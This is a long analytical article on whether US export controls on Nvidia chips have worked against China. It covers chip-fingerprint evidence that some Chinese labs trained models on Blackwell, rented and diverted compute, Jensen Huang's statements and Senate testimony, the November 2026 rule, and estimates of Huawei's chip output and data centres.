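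| Lab | Last main model to match Hopper | First to match Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash and V4-Pro, April 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 |

The sixth match, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training, so the study is better evidence of five large training runs than of six.

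Some labs had not moved to Blackwell. The newest models that the researchers could read from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on another kind of specialised AI chip, and the researchers found no sign of Nvidia chips in the model.

The study has several limits:

- It identifies the chip that created a model's starting values. A lab could in principle then train the model on different chips, though that would be an odd thing to do with a Blackwell cluster at hand.
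- A Hopper match cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100 or H200, so it cannot show whether DeepSeek told the truth about V3's chips.
- An AMD chip, which the US also restricts, can produce the Blackwell patterns if someone configures it in an unusual way. According to Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, the researchers excluded this for V4-Flash by finding 377 values on which the two makers' chips differ. The model matched Nvidia on 363 of them and AMD on none. For the other five models they consider AMD very unlikely but have not excluded it.
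- It does not show where the chips were, how the labs got access to them, or whether anyone broke a rule.

The researchers also estimated how many chips each run needed. They multiplied the parameters used per token by the number of training tokens and by six to get the total arithmetic, then divided by what one chip can do in two or three months at 35 per cent of its top speed. For V3, this gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. For Kimi K3, the best estimate was 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, with a full range of 1,000 to 8,000. At about $70,000 a chip, the largest of these clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million.

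### Four ways to get Nvidia compute

Old stock could explain many of the Hopper matches but not the Blackwell ones, because Chinese companies have never been able to buy Blackwell chips without a US licence, and Unemployment Labs knew of no reported licence. DeepSeek's stockpile therefore helps to explain V3 and R1 but not V4. The other possible sources of chips are licensed sales, rented data centres and diversion.

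Licensed sales kept Nvidia's market share in China high for a time. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that Nvidia still had 55 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025 (Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back*, 2026). But the H200 licences have brought China little. Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that Nvidia had earned nothing from them (The Next Web, 2026). In November Reuters reported that Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping them.

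A Chinese lab can rent chips in an overseas data centre, in Malaysia for example, and use them over the internet without importing any. Wang estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of Chinese firms' AI compute. Before the US tightened its rules in November 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this overseas compute to grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Some US policymakers called renting a loophole. When the US restricted it, the government also asserted that some earlier arrangements had already been unlawful in certain respects, a claim the law firm Morrison Foerster regards as contestable.

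**Diversion** is the hardest source to measure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Using public trade statistics alone, it puts the value of diverted chips for 2026 at about $11 billion or more.

Their public evidence starts with China reporting 75 times as much server value imported from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this gap could be innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which the controls do not cover. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge both points and say that trade figures never match exactly. They rely instead on price. Servers reaching China from Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which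 they think only AI servers could explain.

The price makes it likely that many of these were AI servers, but it does not show which chips they contained, who bought them or whether the seller had a licence. SemiAnalysis says its private data support a larger total, but outsiders cannot check them. The $11 billion is best read as a rough sign that diversion is large.

Ferreira (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that, according to US officials, Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. The fingerprint study is consistent with both claims but cannot confirm either.

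### What Huang said about diversion

Four days before he called the controls a failure at Computex, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" to China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025) reported that he thought Nvidia's hardware was too large to smuggle easily and that customers monitored themselves. Fortune also carried the interview.

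On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee the opposite: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this the first time he had publicly acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China. He still said that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

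Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. Huang testified that he first learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang told the House on 1 December that, to the best of his knowledge, it had not diverted chips (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*).

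By his own account, then, Huang knew of the investigation when he said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. An investigation does not prove wrongdoing, but he should have been more cautious given that there was one.

Huang's change of position also affects his argument about the controls. Progress made only with chips that Washington had chosen to allow would be awkward for the policy's supporters, but if many chips were leaking, some of the Chinese labs' progress came from hardware the controls were meant to keep out. He did not say how many chips had reached China or which labs had used them.

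### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule aimed mainly at rented compute, and it took effect three days later. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure of chip power. Data centres that share their resources as a single network count together. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek used more than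 twice that much compute at once to train V3.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is American-owned. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

Suppliers and lenders reacted before the 90 days were up. Kok and colleagues reported that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia, and that banks had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.

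*Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) describes what two of China's largest technology companies told investors when they reported earnings that week. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, saw no effect on its cloud business, which mostly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But its president, Martin Lau, said the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he said.

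Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the rule would affect the next year's products and services. AI and cloud revenue had just grown by 53 per cent, and he suggested that growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30 and 45 per cent before recovering to 50 per cent or more by 2028. He thought it was too early to know how the rule would affect Alibaba's Qwen models.

Executives on an earnings call usually want to reassure investors, so Lau's admission of a delay is somewhat credible, but it is a forecast made two days after the announcement. Both companies also expect to rely more on Chinese chips, and Lau predicted that the controls would speed up their development.

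The rule may hurt smaller labs more. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that Moonshot and MiniMax are among the most vulnerable, because they would have to rent compute from their larger Chinese rivals. Both are among the four labs whose models matched Blackwell.

### What reliance on Nvidia means for each side

Supporters of the controls can fairly say that nobody has yet tested the policy at full strength. Chinese labs bought chips that were only slightly weakened for the first year, rented better ones abroad until November 2026 and probably used diverted ones too. Good Chinese models built this way therefore do not show whether tighter controls would work. But supporters cannot count every leak as an accident, because the US government took four years to restrict renting. A critic can reasonably judge the policy by how officials enforce it.

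The same evidence counts against the claim that scarcity taught Chinese labs to do without Nvidia. Four of them seem to have started their newest models on Blackwell, even though efficient methods were widely available and the chips were hard to get. DeepSeek is the lab most famous for saving compute, but its engineers still wanted better chips, and it was among the first to switch to Blackwell.

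Tencent's experience suggests that this dependence is now mostly in training. If that is true across the industry, the new rule should first delay or weaken new models, and have much less effect on the services that Chinese companies already run. Existing overseas data centres have until about 17 February 2027 to get their licences, so most of the models that could show this effect do not exist yet.

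## Did the controls strengthen Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers?

Martin Lau of Tencent is not alone in expecting the controls to speed up Chinese chips. Jensen Huang has built his main argument on the same idea. He gave a fuller version than at Computex in a December 2025 talk, transcribed in CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). In April 2026 he defended it against the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose interview is titled *Jensen Huang*. The argument has four steps:

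1. Chinese customers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's.
2. The revenue pays for better chips, and the new users help Huawei improve its software.
3. Developers design their models and programs for Huawei's chips, and stay because switching is costly.
4. China exports the chips, software and models together, and other countries come to depend on them.

Huang cites 5G as a precedent. He told CSIS that US policy had isolated Huawei in China, where it had a billion phone users to itself. Huawei grew large there and then sold its equipment to the countries in Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

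Each step depends on the one before, but the earlier steps could happen without the later ones. Huawei could take over the Chinese market and still sell few chips abroad. Nvidia would then lose a lot of money, but most of the world would keep using American technology.

### Who sells AI chips in China?

Several estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market exist, but they do not all measure the same thing. Tom's Hardware gives figures from the brokerage Bernstein and, in another article, a forecast from the bank Morgan Stanley. Huawei's own claim comes from Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, as reported in *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

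| Source | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, May 2025 | Nvidia fell from nearly 95% to 50% in four years | "The Chinese market", by Nvidia's own unpublished method |
| Bernstein | Nvidia had 66% in 2024 and could fall to about 8% | China's market for AI graphics processors |
| Hutong Research | Nvidia had 55% in 2025 | China's AI chip market |
| Huawei, October 2026 | Ascend has overtaken Nvidia | Only what Huawei can track, with no share disclosed |
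| Morgan Stanley | Chinese suppliers will have about 86% in 2030 | The value of Chinese demand for AI chips |

The independent figures support Huang's claim that Nvidia's market share fell. They also suggest that Nvidia kept more of the market than he said, since Bernstein's 66 per cent and Hutong's 55 per cent are both above his 50. Neither source confirms his starting figure of 95 per cent.

Nvidia's legal sales then nearly disappeared. In the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, licensed H200 chips brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, according to Huxiu.

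Nvidia's share of chip sales in China understates how much Chinese developers still use its chips, because sales estimates leave out chips they rent abroad and may miss chips diverted to China. Counting chips also overstates Huawei's share of computing power, because one new Nvidia chip provides as much as several of Huawei's Ascend chips.

Huawei has not captured all of Nvidia's lost sales. Other Chinese chipmakers have gained too. Fortune (2025) reported that revenue at one of them, Cambricon, rose 4,300 per cent, which is possible only from a very low base. Xu says Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips for the Chinese market, so some customers who lose access to Nvidia go without, while others pay more. Huxiu cites a Reuters report that price quotes for Huawei's Ascend 950DT rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, though mainly because memory had become more expensive.

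### Would Huawei have grown anyway?

China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before the US AI chip controls began in October 2022. The government started a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and a second of about 204 billion in 2019. Huawei launched its Ascend chips in 2018, according to Caixin Global (2025). In 2020, two years before the controls, US sanctions stopped TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's most advanced chips, from making Ascend chips for Huawei, so Huawei needed a Chinese manufacturer.

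A third fund followed in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two combined. The controls may have contributed to its size, but the funds were already growing.

Beijing has also pushed buyers away from Nvidia. Caixin Global reports that Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged security problems with the H20. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. It also held up the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Huang joked at CSIS that Nvidia must be the first company in history "that has been banned on both sides". So the controls alone cannot explain Nvidia's losses since mid-2025.

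Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who studies internet governance, replies that the controls help Beijing reach the goal it already had. His argument has some merit, because a government can pay for chip factories more easily than it can persuade companies to buy worse chips. If Huang's starting figure is right, Nvidia still dominated the market in early 2021, after more than six years of state funding. The controls then took the better chips off the market, which subsidies could not do.

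The generative AI boom weakens the comparison because it began within weeks of the first controls. Demand for AI chips would have soared anyway, and some of it would have gone to Chinese suppliers. Beijing also showed in 2025 that it could steer companies away from Nvidia, though it might not have tried if Washington had never restricted the chips. Without the controls, Huawei would probably still have had generous state support, but fewer customers willing to put up with its chips.

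### Buying chips and making them

ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* distinguishes how many AI chips China can buy from how many it can make, both of which Washington can influence. Controls on Nvidia's chips increase demand for Huawei's, and Huang's argument is about this demand. But Huawei's main problem is supply, and controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced memory limit how many chips it can make.

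Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits on silicon. China cannot buy the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has to use older machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage until 2030.

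Memory is a tighter limit for now. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on them took effect around the end of 2024. Huawei also obtained processors from TSMC through a shell company. Analysts who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found a TSMC processor and South Korean memory.

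So Huawei's growth, like DeepSeek's, owed a good deal to foreign hardware that it had stockpiled or obtained despite the rules. Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, with memory from these sources:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
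| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures are speculative. Epoch inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors.

Huang told Patel that China has "plenty of logic", meaning processors, and plenty of an older type of HBM. But Yu Chengdong, who runs Huawei's phone business, admitted that China's advanced factories cannot meet demand for both phone chips and AI chips, according to Huxiu. SMIC's factories are full, and customers face long waits.

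The case for selling Nvidia chips to hold Huawei back is weaker as long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, because extra Nvidia chips would mostly add to China's compute instead of replacing Huawei's Ascend chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia's return could still hurt Huawei later by pushing down Huawei's prices and giving developers less reason to work on its software.

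Equipment controls may also backfire eventually. Paul Triolo argues that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they needed. But Epoch AI does not expect Chinese versions of the most advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

### How fast is Huawei catching up?

At CSIS, Huang said that China's chip industry had "doubled, doubled, doubled" while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30 per cent a year. At those rates, he said, catching up "doesn't take long".

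The arithmetic is right. Take a hypothetical producer that makes a tenth as much as its rival. It doubles its output every year, and the rival grows by 30 per cent. They are level after *t* years, when:

0.1 × 2^t = 1.3^t

t = ln 10 ÷ ln (2 ÷ 1.3) ≈ 5.3 years

If the larger rival also doubles every year, the smaller producer stays at a tenth of its size. The relevant rival is Nvidia, which has been growing much faster than 30 per cent. Huang agreed when Patel remarked that Nvidia had doubled its revenue year after year. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's revenue was 106 per cent higher than a year earlier.

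Revenue also rises with prices, so output is a better test. Epoch AI estimates it as follows:

| | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend chips | 0.8 million | 1.5 million | 88% |
| Nvidia AI chips | 4.5 million | 5.9 million | 31% |

These growth rates, measured in number of chips, are close to the ones Huang gave. If they continued, Huawei would match Nvidia's chip output around 2030. But the two companies' chips differ greatly in computing power. Epoch converts them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power on paper. Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power.

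Nvidia's compute output is also growing faster than its chip count. Its best chips in 2025 each had the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so the 4.5 million chips it sold that year were equivalent to at most 11.3 million H100s. By this rough calculation, its output at least doubled in 2026. Huawei's output grew by about 45 per cent if all its 2025 chips were 910Cs, which are each equivalent to about 0.76 H100s. Some were weaker, so growth was probably higher, but there is little sign that Huawei is catching up.

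Huawei may even fall further behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide, which Epoch considers implausible, it would reach about 11 per cent.

Still, Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That would pay for a lot of research, even though Nvidia's data-centre business takes in as much in about 12 days.

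### What Chinese developers do with Ascend chips

Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei makes up for this by connecting more chips. One of its systems links 384, and it planned to ship another with 8,192 at the end of 2026. Distant chips in the larger system share connections, so its speed depends heavily on how well software divides the work.

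Software was a serious problem at first. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, and Huawei sent engineers to help. They could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI.

Chinese developers have since made progress, mostly with inference:

- In June 2026 about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips handled the post-training of a DeepSeek model. Post-training refines a model after pre-training and usually takes much less compute.
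- In September, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. That is half of all the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek meant to use them for inference and had no plans to train on them.
- In December, TechNode reported DeepSeek's statement that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

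DeepSeek also plans to train its next model on Ascend chips. A full training run would be much stronger evidence that Chinese labs can do without Nvidia, but DeepSeek has not done one yet, and R2 is a reason for caution. Meituan says it has already trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible.

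The controls probably did help Huawei improve its software. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which Chinese labs run demanding work on Huawei's Ascend chips, find faults and help Huawei fix them. The better software then attracts more work. American labs have long helped Nvidia in this way, and the controls push Chinese labs to do the same for Huawei. Epoch thinks the cycle has only just begun and that Huawei's software is still years behind.

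### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a useful test of Huang's argument that cheap energy lets China make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's compute for Epoch AI, mainly from satellite images.

They used the number, size and type of cooling units on each building to work out how much heat the units could remove, which shows roughly how much power the computers inside can use. Four finished buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Blurred colours around the fans showed that they were turning, which helped establish that three of the buildings were in use.

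The images cannot show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred that from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips are installed four months after they are sold. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The true figure could plausibly be from 36,000 to 141,000.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much compute as Huawei's Horinger site. At the top of the estimated range, Horinger would have about 12 per cent of Colossus 2's compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

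Horinger is not the largest Chinese site, and one data centre does not represent the whole country. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts another site in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100-equivalents and projects 388,000 by late 2027. Huang is right that China can build and power large sites, but cheap energy is of limited use without enough good chips.

### Would developers be locked in?

Huang told Patel it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei's chips first. He fears that Chinese developers will optimise open models for those chips, and that countries adopting the models will then buy the chips too.

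Patel doubted that this would tie anyone to Huawei. American labs already move their models between chips, and Anthropic uses Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's. Huang replied that switching takes a lot of work, and that buyers in the Middle East or the global south will want whatever works best straight away. He is probably right about smaller buyers. But according to Huxiu, DeepSeek has released tools that let developers use the same Python interface for Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, which makes it easier to switch in either direction.

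Patel also pointed out that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China without preventing the rise of Chinese rivals. Huang answered that computing is different because people stay with the chips their software was written for. But that loyalty should also make Chinese developers reluctant to leave Nvidia, which is a difficulty for his argument. Huang said that people with no better choice "take the only choice" they have. This is consistent, but it implies that developers switch to Huawei only where the controls actually cut them off from Nvidia. Some labs were still getting access to Blackwell, so the cutoff was far from complete before the November 2026 rule.

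Patel's larger worry was that extra compute would let Chinese labs build models capable of serious cyberattacks sooner and run many more copies of them. Huang agreed that America should be first and have more compute, but said China already had enough for the dangers Patel described. His reply does not address the number of copies, since an attacker running a thousand times as many can attack far more targets.

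They also disagreed about exports. Patel thought Huawei's chips would struggle abroad because Nvidia would have much better manufacturing. Huang replied that Blackwell was 50 times better than Hopper although its transistors had improved by only about 75 per cent, so design and software matter more than transistors. Both companies can benefit from better design, but Nvidia will also keep its manufacturing advantage.

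Huawei has exported few Ascend chips so far, and in April 2026 Epoch AI had no evidence of significant sales outside China. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported in September that Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Four days later, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that it had put its global plans on hold. Limited supply also weakens the 5G precedent, because Huawei built up its 5G business while TSMC could still make its chips, and it now depends on SMIC. The Council on Foreign Relations expects China's shortage of AI chips to get worse as demand grows, which would leave Huawei with few to export for some years.
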